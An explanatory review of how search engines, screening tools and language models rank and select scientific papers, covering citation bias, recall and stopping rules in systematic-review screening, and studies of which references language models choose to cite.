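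After training, the model needs only a title and an abstract, so it can place a new paper among similar ones before anyone has cited it. Its measure of similarity still reflects past citing habits. If two groups study the same drug but don't cite each other, the training does nothing to bring their papers together and may push them apart. A reader who follows one group could then get fewer recommendations from the other, though shared vocabulary in the abstracts would limit the effect.

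Another approach, *collaborative filtering*, uses the behaviour of other readers and ignores the text. A common formula measures the similarity of two papers by dividing the number of people who saved both by the square root of the product of their separate totals. If 100 people saved paper X, 100 saved paper Y and 40 saved both, the similarity is 40 / √(100 × 100) = 0.4. If only four people saved paper Z, and all four also saved X, the similarity of Z and X is 4 / √(4 × 100) = 0.2. Someone who saved X would therefore see Y recommended before Z, because more people have found Y. The method cannot recommend a paper that nobody has saved, because it has no similarity to any other paper.

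*Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (Färber, Coutinho and Yuan, 2023) separates biases that originate with people from those the recommender introduces, and describes the impact and prevalence of each. The distinction matters when correcting a system, because a fix for one kind of bias can leave the other in place. Weighting clicks by position can undo an effect of the page's layout, but if readers trust famous laboratories more than unknown ones, the corrected clicks will still reflect that preference.

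### Search with language models

Newer tools often use a language model to rerank results, so developers can write a standard of importance into the prompt in plain English. The search system in *SPAR* (2025) uses a prompt that puts authority first and instructs the model to rank papers higher if they come from top venues or if their authors have a higher h-index or more citations. Relevance comes third and need only be "reasonable". The model must combine all of this into a single "relevance score", so anyone who saw only the score would not know how much of it came from the authors' reputations.

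*Idea2Prior* (2026) uses a language model for a similar job, but one of its prompts defines relevance by the user's query and research idea. The model scores each paper from 0 to 3 and gives a short reason based on the evidence supplied. A developer could turn one kind of system into the other by rewriting a few lines of the prompt, without any retraining.

Language models also change how a search finds candidate papers. Ai2's newer research assistant, Asta, rewrites the user's query, follows citations from one paper to another and explains why each result is relevant, according to a description quoted by infoDOCKET. Following citations can favour heavily cited papers even if the final ranking ignores citation counts, because a search can reach a paper with 1,000 citations from 1,000 others.

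Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026), based on more than 258,000 queries, found that queries to these tools were seven times longer than in traditional search and that people moved through the results out of order. Corrections for position bias measured on an ordinary results page may therefore not apply to AI-powered tools.

Google launched Google Scholar Labs on November 18, 2025. According to Google (2025), the tool breaks a detailed research question into topics and relationships, searches Google Scholar for all of them, evaluates the results, and explains how each paper it selects answers the question. Users cannot sort or limit the results by citation count or by a journal's impact factor. Critics say this removes a guide to quality, which could matter most to newcomers who don't know a field's good journals. However, both numbers are poor guides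 to any single paper, and a tool meant to find answers to a detailed question might do better without them.

Users have lost the control, but they can still see citation counts. The blogger aarontay tested Scholar Labs within a day of its launch and reported in *Scholar Labs Early Review* that the usual counts appeared next to each paper.

Google's announcement leaves it unclear whether citations still affect which papers appear in Scholar Labs, but aarontay's tests suggest that they probably do, at least indirectly. Scholar Labs ran several searches for a question, 11 in one case, and then seemed to work down the combined results, adding papers to the page as it judged them relevant. It usually paused after finding ten, and stopped entirely after finding 50 relevant papers or evaluating about 300 results, whichever came first. If those 300 results come from Google Scholar's ordinary ranking,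 then citations, venue and author still help determine which papers the language model reads. aarontay warned that these first impressions might be wrong or soon out of date.

A cutoff like this can exclude many relevant papers. aarontay cites a test of ordinary Google Scholar in which the index contained 97.2% of the papers reviewers wanted. A realistic query matched 72.6% of them, and only 46.4% were among the first 1,000 results, the most Google Scholar will display. Scholar Labs examines fewer than a third as many results, although its multiple searches may make up for some of the loss.

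### Whether citation counts improve a ranking

An operator might defend the use of citation counts by arguing that they help find the papers experts would choose. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tested a version of this claim. The task was to predict which sources review articles cited at particular points in their text. An embedding model first ranked passages from possible sources by similarity. The researchers then blended that ranking with one based on citation count or recency, varying the weights in steps of 0.1.

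The blends generally made the predictions worse, lowering both recall and the *hit rate* (how often the list includes a correct source) for most lengths of the results list. Highly cited papers are cited more often overall, almost by definition. But among papers with similar content, these reviews were not much more likely to cite the most cited or the newest, so adding either signal mostly pushed correct sources down the list.

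An older experiment had a similar result. *Learning to Rank Scientific Documents from the Crowd* (2016) compared automatic rankings of a paper's references with rankings by authors. On a scale of agreement from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), ranking by citation impact scored −0.10, slightly worse than no relationship. Ranking by how many times the paper mentioned each reference matched the authors' rankings better.

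These results weaken the case for boosting citations to improve relevance, which is how Murray justified it at Semantic Scholar. They don't address the argument of Scholar Labs' critics, who want citation counts as a sign of quality, because neither experiment measured the quality of the papers that authors cited or ranked highly. The 2026 result comes from one dataset of review articles and one starting order. It could differ for a search engine with different users, so the operator would need to run the test there.

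## How screening tools decide which papers a reviewer reads

ASReview, a free screening tool from Utrecht, ranks papers by their titles and abstracts alone, so citation counts, venues and famous authors have no effect on the order. The review team makes the value judgements in screening when it decides how many relevant papers it is willing to miss and how to describe what it is looking for.

A systematic review starts with a deliberately broad search of biomedical databases such as MEDLINE and Embase. According to *A comprehensive systematic review dataset is a rich resource*, such searches often return more than 10,000 records, and on average only 3% are relevant. Traditionally, at least two people read every title and abstract independently, and the team then reads the full text of the papers that pass. Some software removes records before anyone reads them. Covidence, a commercial platform,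 can tag each record as a possible randomised trial or not, and reviewers can set the second group aside. ASReview keeps every record but changes the order in which reviewers see them.

### The active-learning loop

ASReview's cycle of labelling and reordering is a form of *active learning*, in which a model uses each label a person gives to decide which paper to show next. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool that reimplements ASReview's original algorithm. The software turns each title and abstract into numbers and trains a classifier on the papers the reviewer has labelled, starting with a few examples. The classifier estimates how likely each remaining paper is to be relevant. After the reviewer labels the paper most likely to be relevant, the software retrains the classifier and reorders the remaining papers.

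The numbers are TF-IDF weights, which are high for words that appear often in one paper and rarely in the rest of the collection. The original classifier, naive Bayes, compares how common each word is in relevant and irrelevant papers. In simplified form, if "haemophilia" appears in 40% of the relevant abstracts so far and 2% of the irrelevant ones, finding it in a new abstract multiplies the odds of relevance by 20. The method is "naive" because it multiplies these factors as if words occurred independently.

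A paper ranks highly if it uses the same words as the papers the reviewer has already accepted. A relevant paper may rank far down the list if it uses unusual vocabulary or has no abstract. Missing abstracts are fairly common. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a dataset for testing screening in software engineering, still lacked 13.6% of its abstracts after its creators tried to fill the gaps.

### Recall, precision and work saved

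Evaluations of screening tools mostly use two measures besides recall, which medical researchers often call sensitivity. *Precision* is the share of the selected papers that are relevant. *Work saved over sampling* is the share of records left unread minus the share of relevant papers missed. It subtracts the missed share because someone reading in random order could skip 5% of the records and expect to miss 5% of the relevant papers.

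Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, and reading the top 2,000 finds 95 of them. Recall is 95% and precision is 95 / 2,000 = 4.75%. Work saved is 75%, which is the 80% of records left unread minus the 5% of relevant records missed. That is within the usual range for benchmark tests, since *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, reports that recent tools save about 49% to 87% of the work at 95% recall.

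The formula itself contains a value judgement. In this example, missing one more relevant paper lowers the score by 0.01, and leaving 100 more records unread raises it by the same amount. At a minute per abstract, a missed study counts the same as an hour and 40 minutes of reading. That weight seems far too low for a review of a drug's safety. Researchers partly avoid the problem by comparing the work saved at a fixed recall of 95%, but choosing 95% is also a value judgement.

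Accuracy is a poor measure of a screening tool. If only 100 of 10,000 records were relevant, a tool that rejected every record would be 99% accurate and find nothing. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) therefore checked whether published tests of language-model screeners treated missing a relevant study and including an irrelevant one as different kinds of error.

### The papers that come last

Five missed papers matter more if they have something in common. Suppose six of the 100 relevant papers are about children. If the tool missed five papers at random, the reviewer would find 5.7 of those six on average. But if papers about children use different vocabulary, all five missed papers could be among them. The tool would then find 95% of the relevant papers overall but only one of the six about children. Random misses would produce that result about once in 12.5 million reviews. The team might estimate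 the drug's average effect quite well yet have almost no evidence about children. The same could happen to papers in another language, or to negative results if authors describe them differently.

Byrne, Hofstee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Active learning model and prior knowledge on discovery time*, studied which papers a reviewer reaches last. They simulated screening 5,920 records on software faults, 48 of them relevant, with ten combinations of classifier and text representation. On average, the simulated reviewer reached the easiest relevant paper after 26 records and the hardest after 1,682.

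The team then used each relevant paper in turn as the starting example, with ASReview's default model of the time. This did not significantly change the order, and a reviewer would still have to screen about 1,318 records to find the hardest paper, with a standard deviation of 20. The choice of starting examples may matter less than one would expect, at least in this dataset. The result also suggests misses are not random, because the same paper comes last whichever example the reviewer starts with.

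Byrne and colleagues did not investigate why some papers are hard to find, but they suggest that the abstracts of these papers may differ from those of other relevant papers, or that the original reviewers may have labelled them wrongly. The way the software turned text into numbers affected the order more than the classifier did, so a reviewer could switch to a different representation partway through, which might move some low-ranked papers up the list.

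Missing the last papers doesn't always change a review's conclusions. *Active learning-based systematic reviewing using switching classification models* recalculated a meta-analysis on depression without them, and Byrne and colleagues report that the conclusions stayed the same. This is reassuring for averages, but less so for a rare side effect that only one paper reports.

### When to stop reading

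A reviewer cannot know how many relevant papers are left, so every stopping rule is partly a guess. *When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) tested three simple rules in 35,000 simulations on five completed reviews and found that none was reliable.

One stopping rule estimates the number of relevant papers from a random sample. If 5 of 100 sampled papers are relevant, the reviewer expects 500 in a set of 10,000 and stops after finding that many. This worked in only 2% of simulations. In about 40%, the estimate was too high, so the reviewer would never have reached it. In the rest, the reviewer stopped too early, in one case missing 84 relevant papers.

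Another rule is to stop after a long run of irrelevant papers. The run needed to find every relevant paper averaged 2% of the records in one review and 31% in another. Reviewers often use much shorter runs. Kempny and colleagues describe a review of organised crime whose team stopped after 100 irrelevant papers in a row, about 0.3% of the 35,353 records, and later found more relevant papers among those they had skipped. *Measuring eHealth Literacy in the European Economic Area* used the same run of 100. Its team read 2,523 of 8,199 English records from the first search and acknowledged they might have missed some relevant papers.

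The third rule is to read a fixed share of the records. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) set a minimum of 8% and a maximum of 33%, because earlier simulations had found that this was typically enough for 95% recall. In the simulations by Kempny and colleagues, finding every relevant paper took an average of 2.9% of the records in one review and 76.9% in another. They counted even one missed paper as a failure, so all three rules would probably work better for a team that accepts 95% recall than they did in these simulations.

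A statistical test can give a reviewer more confidence, but it takes more reading. In the example above, the reviewer has found 95 relevant papers. If recall were below 95%, at least six relevant papers would remain among the 8,000 unread records. The reviewer now reads these records in random order. If six relevant papers remained, the chance of finding none in the first 3,150 records would be just under 5%, so a reviewer who finds none can stop with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%. By then they would have read 5,150 records in total instead of 2,000.

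*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan et al., 2024) states that review guidelines did not yet approve using screening tools to reduce human screening, because of uncertainty about missed studies. The EPPI Centre, a research centre at University College London that develops review methods, tells its users that the choice largely depends on whether the risk of missing a relevant study is acceptable.

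### Screening by language model

A language model can screen papers without labelled examples. The team writes its inclusion criteria as a prompt, and the model checks each paper against them. As *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) explains, the software can collect a decision on each criterion and combine these decisions into one verdict.

How a screening tool combines its criteria affects how many relevant papers reach the reviewer. Suppose a paper must pass five criteria, and the model correctly passes a relevant paper on each one 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the paper passes all five with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86%. Each added criterion lowers recall a little further.

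The team also has to decide how to handle abstracts that leave out a relevant detail. A human screener who can't tell whether a study included teenagers will often keep it and check the full text, while a model may treat the missing detail as a failure to meet the criteria. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) found similar disagreements about a paper's focus. In one review, the model excluded papers because the topic was not their main focus, but human screeners kept them for full-text reading. The model also made the opposite error, including a case study of diabetes management in a review about open-source software because the abstract mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin.

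### Tests of Elicit and GPT-5

Elicit, a commercial research assistant, searches for papers and screens them. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) gave it the questions from four completed reviews on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. For each question, Elicit picked the 500 papers it rated most relevant, scored them against criteria that the researchers had adjusted to match the original review, and set its own cutoff.

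| | Elicit, average | Original reviews, average |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Precision | 41.8% | 7.55% |

The precision figures are not quite comparable. Elicit's figure is calculated from the papers left after its own screening, while the figure for the original reviews is calculated from everything their searches returned before screening. The sensitivity gap is a fairer comparison, although 94.5% probably overstates the sensitivity of the original reviews, because it leaves out papers that neither method found.

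Most of the papers Elicit missed were lost in the search. Of the 195 papers included in the original reviews, 91 never reached Elicit's top 500, although 76 of those 91 were in Semantic Scholar, the index it searches. Elicit's screening then rejected another 34, often because of uncertainty about an age range, a publication year or whether a study took place in the UK. One breast reconstruction study met every criterion but was rejected because it scored 4.8 and the cutoff was above 4.8, even though Elicit included other papers with the same score.

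Elicit also found 11 eligible papers that the original searches had missed, several of them outside MEDLINE and Embase. Lau and Golder concluded that it was a useful supplement but could not replace a traditional search.

They ran these tests in February and March 2025, and Elicit has changed since then. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, reported much better results in November 2026. When given the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews as queries, Elicit's search found, on average, 95.0% of the studies included in each review. In a separate test on 108 reviews, its abstract screening kept 96.9% of the relevant papers and rejected 92.5% of the irrelevant ones.

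Half of the eight authors work for Elicit and the other half for Pfizer, so an independent test would be valuable. They don't report how many papers each search returned, and a longer list makes high recall easier to achieve. Abstract screening had a precision of 70.1%, but about 15% of the papers in the test were relevant. Precision would fall sharply in an ordinary review, where that share is much smaller. With the same error rates and 100 relevant papers among 10,000, Elicit would keep about 97 relevant papers and 740 irrelevant ones. Precision would then be roughly 12%, though reviewers would still have far fewer papers to read.

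Elicit says that this kind of search is less transparent and reproducible than a keyword search, and it now offers both. Other tools have mostly had lower recall. Slides on the National Academies website summarise 18 studies of AI literature searches. Recall ranged from 0% to 97%, with a median of 17%.

In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) tested ranking separately from search. They rebuilt the searches for 25 recent Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 rank all 144,120 abstracts, using each review's criteria and one example of an included study. Of the papers reporting an included study's main results, 79.4% were in the top 15%, but a reviewer would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find all of them. The researchers could not explain why some of these papers ranked so low.

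Sung and colleagues also ran ASReview on ten of the reviews, and 89% of the included papers were among the first 500 it showed. The test stopped at 500, about 6% of the abstracts in an average review, so ASReview might have found the rest soon afterwards. They concluded that people still need to read every abstract to find every eligible study.

### What human screeners miss

Perfect recall is a harsh standard, because people don't reach it either. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomised trial in which volunteers on a Cochrane platform each screened 100 abstracts. If two people each missed 13% independently, and a paper needed only one of them to keep it, they would together miss about 1.7% (0.13 × 0.13). The true figure is likely to be higher, because the same abstracts tend to confuse both people. Screeners also disagree about what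 qualifies. *The AI risk repository* reports that two of its authors compared their decisions on 23 records before the main screening began, and disagreed on two.

Screeners also get tired and wrongly exclude relevant papers. Byrne and colleagues mention a proposal to use active learning to recover these papers. Most evaluations would not show this benefit because they treat the original reviewers' decisions as correct. If a tool finds a relevant paper that those reviewers overlooked, the evaluation counts it as a false positive.

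The best argument for these tools may be that they let a team search more widely. Byrne and colleagues describe a mental health review whose search returned 165,046 records. The team screened the 11,000 or so that ranked highest. Without the ranking, the team would probably have had to narrow the search, and a narrower search can also miss relevant papers.

### What evidence-synthesis bodies require

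Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, issued a joint position statement in 2025 with three similar organisations: the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Flemyng and colleagues (2025) allow review authors to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. Review authors remain responsible for the result, must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, and must keep people overseeing its use. They should also consider who will use the review and how much risk of error is tolerable. Flemyng and colleagues warn that developers may have trained or tested a tool only on English or open-access papers. They also suggest that AI could serve as a second screener in rapid reviews, where often only one person reads the abstracts.

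RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), whose aims all four organisations support, gives more detailed guidance. Cochrane reproduces its advice that tools such as Elicit are acceptable for exploring the literature but should not be part of formal evidence retrieval. For screening, Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* states that any use of AI requires validation within the review itself, even if the tool has performed well on someone else's topic.

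This requirement is sensible but can take a lot of work to meet. Suppose a team screens a random sample by hand, and the tool finds all 20 relevant papers in it. The tool's true recall could still be as low as 86%, because a tool with 86% recall would find all 20 about one time in 20. To show recall of at least 95% with the same confidence, the tool would have to find 59 out of 59. If 1% of records are relevant, the team would need to screen about 5,900 records by hand, which would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

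The evidence-synthesis community has not agreed on how much sensitivity is enough. Flemyng acknowledges this in *Right tool, right job* and describes the limits Cochrane set for CESAR, its study of AI tools in roughly 15 review updates. Cochrane will drop a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The first two tools in the study are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge.

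The 80% and 95% thresholds come from a survey of what people expect from AI in evidence synthesis. Gartlehner reports in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that three-quarters of users expected more than 80% and three-quarters expected less than 95%. He also disclosed that RTI International, one of his two institutions, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge. A survey is a reasonable and unusually open way to choose a threshold, but it measures what the people surveyed would accept, and patients who might suffer from an overlooked side effect could reasonably ask for a higher one.

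## Which papers language models choose to cite

A language model can produce references from memory or choose among papers found by a search. Researchers have tested these tasks separately because models can fail at them in different ways. A model working from memory may invent references, and it may recall famous papers more easily than obscure ones. When a model chooses from a supplied list, it is given every candidate's title and abstract, so poor recall cannot explain its omissions.

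### References from memory

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the reference lists of 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences. They gave GPT-4 each paper's abstract and introduction and asked it to suggest a reference for every citation, 3,066 in all. The papers all appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the lists.

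In a study first posted in May 2024, Algaba and colleagues compared the references GPT-4 suggested for papers with the works those papers actually cited. About 64% of the suggestions matched a real paper in Semantic Scholar. The median citation count of these matches was 1,326 higher than that of the works actually cited, and the gap remained after the team controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. By August they had added GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which gave similar results, though all three models are now old.

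Checking that the suggested papers exist may have widened this gap. A famous title appears in thousands of reference lists, so a model is more likely to reproduce it without errors. If the model gets the title of a real but obscure paper wrong, the suggestion counts as non-existent and is left out of the comparison.

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers from many fields. They asked it to suggest as many references for each paper as the paper really had, 274,951 in total. About 43% of the suggested references existed. These had more citations than an equal number of each paper's most cited real references. About 90% of them were in the top 10% of their field and year by citations, and more than 60% were in the top 1%,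 over twice the share among the papers' own references.

GPT-4o's suggestions were about as close in meaning to each paper's topic as the paper's own references were, so it was not just listing famous papers. But only 8.78% of the suggestions that exist appeared in the paper's own reference list. Compared with the paper's own references, the existing suggestions had shorter titles, fewer authors and more prestigious journals, and they included fewer self-citations. Both groups had the same median publication year, and GPT-4o's apparent preference for recent work came from the references it invented.

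Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, used the same 10,000 papers to test whether a classifier could tell GPT-4o's reference lists from the papers' original lists. They turned each list into a network whose links show which papers cite each other. A classifier that used only the shape of the network was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method could tell either kind of list from random papers in the same field about 90% of the time. Using embeddings of the titles instead raised the accuracy of telling GPT-4o's lists from the originals to 83%, and neural networks that combined titles with links reached 93%.

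The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were similar, with 54% accuracy from shape and 77% from titles. A classifier trained only on GPT-4o's lists distinguished Claude's lists from human authors' lists 72% of the time, so the two models seem to differ from human authors in partly the same way. Mobini and colleagues did not establish which differences in the titles the classifiers detected, but they suggest that the models may prefer recent work, prestigious work or methods.

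Newer models also favour highly cited papers. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language processing. They hid one citing sentence at a time, and the model wrote a replacement with the same number of references. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose for the same type of citation. For GPT-5.1, the ratio was 3.6.

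The models were also less critical than the authors. In 19% of the original citations, the authors disagreed with the cited work or presented their own as an improvement on it, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' citations. The models replaced a critical citation with a supportive one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, and made the opposite change in 3.6% to 7.6%. This may affect which papers the models cite, because authors tend to criticise newer and less cited work. The works they criticised typically had about 322 citations, while those they cited in support had 583.

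Some of these errors were unavoidable because the model was given only the sentences just before and after the gap, the paper's title and a few other details, which often would not show that the author disagreed with someone. This would explain errors in both directions, but not why the models turned criticism into support much more often than the reverse. A language model did the labelling, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, but a second model used as a check found even fewer critical citations.

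### Choosing from the same thirty papers

None of these tests let the model search for papers. A tool that searches first should find obscure papers more easily, but the model still has to choose which of the results to cite. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate that choice.

Researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was very famous or completely obscure. For each of 120 prompts, the team drew 30 of the papers at random and asked a model to write a short review or position piece that cited at most ten of them. The model received the real titles and abstracts, but the team invented an author's surname for each paper, assigned it a random year, and hid its venue and citation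 count. This setup prevented search engine rankings and famous names from affecting the choice.

Even if a model chose at random, some papers would get more citations than others. To measure the effect of luck, the team took the same 30 papers for each prompt, picked as many at random as the model had cited, and repeated this 150 times. The most cited tenth (12 papers) received 15.6% of the random citations, compared with the 10% they would have received if every paper had been cited equally often.

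The team tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all concentrated their citations much more than this. The most-cited tenth of papers received between 23.3% of citations (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The 12 papers Gemini cited most received about 30 citations each, although the average paper appeared in only 30 prompts.

Each model also never cited between 2 and 20 of the papers. Random choice would pick a given paper about one time in three, so a paper that appears 30 times would never be cited with probability (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000. The models must have repeatedly passed over the same papers. The four lightest and oldest models were closest to random choice, so there is little reason to expect newer models to spread their citations more evenly.

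The size of the effect depends on the ten-paper limit. When the team removed the limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices no longer differed detectably from random. Real reviews have limits too, but someone who asks for a long reference list may see much less concentration than the team found with the limit.

### One preference across eleven models

The team calculated how much more or less often than chance each model cited each of the 120 papers, then compared the models by correlating these numbers. A correlation of 0 means two models' preferences are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly. The average correlation across the eleven models was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. A single common pattern explained 68% to 73% of the variation. Models from different companies agreed almost as closely (correlations of 0.63 to 0.70) as models from the same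 company (0.77 to 0.83). In 2.5% of cases, all eleven models cited the same paper from the same list, which would happen about five times in a million if they chose independently.

The shared pattern favoured work on core methods and theory over applied work. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" ranked near the top, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D ranked near the bottom. The team scored each paper by how often it used methods words such as "teacher" and "logit" rather than application words such as "speech" and "medical". This score correlated with the shared pattern at 0.54. The team chose the word lists and analysed the pattern after the fact, so the score is better as a rough description than as an explanation.

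No developer seems to have chosen this preference, but it puts applied papers at a disadvantage, as a weight in a ranking formula would. Someone who switches to another company's model will probably get much the same selection.

Using several models at once also does little to reduce the overlap between reference lists. Two random lists from this experiment would share 0.83 papers on average, while two lists by the same model shared about 0.50 more. Mixing all eleven models equally reduced this excess only to 0.36, or 72% of the original.

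Mixing models averages out only the preferences they do not share. If 70% of the variance in each model's preferences is common to all of them and the other 30% is its own, an equal mix of L models keeps 0.70 + 0.30/L of the excess. With eleven models that is 0.73, close to the measured figure, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.70.

The team also searched for the best mix, choosing the weights on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half. About 55% of the excess remained. This mix did better than an equal one mainly because it dropped eight of the models and kept the three that concentrated least. The best single model left about 60%, so mixing was only slightly better than using that model alone.

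### Tracing the preference to the text

The 120 papers are public, so the models might have recognised the wording of the abstracts and remembered which papers people cite. To test this, the team had each of the eleven models rewrite all the titles and abstracts, then ran GPT-5 mini on every version. Four of the rewrites passed strict checks for changed wording and preserved meaning. GPT-5 mini's preferences on these four correlated with its original ones at 0.96 to 1.00, after correction for noise. The correlation fell to about 0.92 for two rewrites that summarised the abstracts and so lost some of their meaning.

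Another test moved each title and abstract to a different paper's place in the experiment, but left the invented surname, the year and the position in each list unchanged. About 97% of GPT-5 mini's preference moved with the text, and 98% of GPT-4.1 mini's did. A preference based on surname or position would have stayed with the original place.

The content of the papers accounted for about 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences. The surname and year accounted for about 5%, and most of that came from the surname, even though the team had assigned surnames at random. Real tools often show real names and venues, which can introduce further biases, such as the gender biases that Jiangen He (2025) studied in *Who Gets Cited?*.

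### Adding papers written by models

The team also ran the experiment for twelve rounds with eight OpenAI and Google models. They left out the Claude models, which did not reliably keep to the limit of ten over repeated rounds. After each round, the 120 papers that a model had just written joined the pool, so by the last round only one paper in twelve was real.

On average, when a real paper appeared in a list, the models cited it 33% of the time in the first round and 63% of the time in the last. Real papers' share of all citations still fell from 100% to 15.6%, because the later lists included so few of them. The citation rate rose at least partly because real papers competed most strongly with each other, and each list came to contain fewer of them. The team confirmed this by comparing lists within the same round. For the model with the strongest effect, each additional real paper in a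 list lowered another real paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points.

In this experiment, citing a paper never made it more likely to appear again, so the experiment did not capture the feedback between citations and exposure in real search engines.

### Whether the agreement is good judgement

The models might choose similar papers because those papers are good choices. The prompts limited the models to ten references on a broad topic, "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning", and a sensible writer might well prefer papers on the main methods to one on detecting objects in 3D. If the models are choosing well, experts who read the same abstracts should make similar choices.

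Alemohammad and colleagues asked eight researchers who knew the field to choose papers for 53 of the 120 prompts, using the same lists and limit as the models. The experts only had to select papers, whereas the models had also written an article, so the team reran the models and asked for just a list of references.

| Same 53 prompts | Citations to the top tenth | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
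| Models writing an article | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Models giving only a list | 22.9–34.5% | 6–53 |
| Experts | 18.9% | 2 |
| Random choice | 18–19% | 1–2 |

The experts' choices were spread about as evenly as random ones and overlapped with the leading models' choices no more than chance would predict. The leading models' choices overlapped with one another at about twice the chance rate. This is good evidence that a competent reader would not necessarily choose the papers the models chose.

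The comparison with experts is weak evidence that the models chose badly. One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the comparison depends heavily on one person. The experts' choices on half of the prompts also barely predicted their choices on the other half. A careful expert might produce this result by building a different argument from each list, but selecting papers at random would produce it too. Nobody judged whether the experts' selections would have made better reviews than the models'.

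The experts may also have shared some of the models' preference. Their choices correlated at 0.26 with the score for core methods, and a small, noisy sample tends to make such correlations look weaker than they are. The team estimated that the variance of any stable preference among the experts was at most 7.5% of the average model's, which means the experts' preferences could typically be up to about 27% as large (the square root of 0.075).

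Agreement between the models is only weak evidence that they are right. Bergström pointed out that human experts can converge on something that isn't real, and this applies more strongly to models, which probably learned from much of the same text. Agreement among eleven such models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among eleven independent judges. As with citation forecasts, nobody can test whether the shared preference is good judgement without first stating what the references are for. The answer might also differ in other fields, since all 120 papers came from one topic in machine learning.

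Alemohammad and colleagues leave two explanations open. The models may have absorbed a consensus from their training data about which papers, or which kinds of paper, scientists cite. In that case, hiding citation counts does not remove the influence of past popularity, because the model has already learned it. Alternatively, the models may have come to share a judgement about how a citable paper reads. A new paper by an unknown author could then do well if its abstract fits that judgement, while an applied paper could do badly however useful it is.

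The paraphrase test doesn't separate these explanations, because a model could recognise a paper from its ideas as well as from its wording. No model could have seen the model-written papers in training. Each model still favoured some of these papers over others, but the correlation between models was only 0.20, compared with 0.68 for the real papers. This hints that the models agree on real papers because they absorbed a consensus in training. However, the model-written papers may have been too alike for models with the same judgement to tell them apart. A better test would use papers that people wrote after the models' training data ended, because the models could not have absorbed those papers' citation records.

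## Models trained to score a paper's importance

A developer who trains a model to score papers has to choose a target for it to match, such as citation counts, journal decisions or experts' grades, and that target becomes the model's standard of importance. By contrast, no developer seems to have chosen the preferences that language models show when they pick references.

### Predicting which paper has more citations

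In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers has more citations. They define a paper's potential impact as E[c₁] + E[c₂] + E[c₃] + …, where E[cₜ] is the expected number of new citations in year t. Two papers can be ranked even if both sums are infinite. For example, a paper that gets ten citations a year forever ranks above one that gets eight, because its lead keeps growing.

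The team built the training data from arXiv papers published up to 2024. They paired papers from the same narrow subject category and about the same date, so that older papers and larger fields would have no advantage. They kept a pair only if the two citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

For each pair, the model read the titles, abstracts and dates, then reasoned in writing and answered A or B, eight separate times. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it named the more cited paper and 0 if it didn't, and training made answers that beat the group's average more likely. If six of the eight were right, the average was 0.75, so training encouraged those six and discouraged the other two. Because the reward depended only on the final answer, the model could learn any pattern that predicts citations,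 even one unrelated to merit.

The team tested each pair twice, with the papers in both orders, and counted the model as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for the best version, which the team built on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-30B:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
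| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6% on the first test. The trained model's lead of 11 pairs out of 1,000 could easily be luck, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science. Still, the training made a fairly small model about as good at the task as a leading one.

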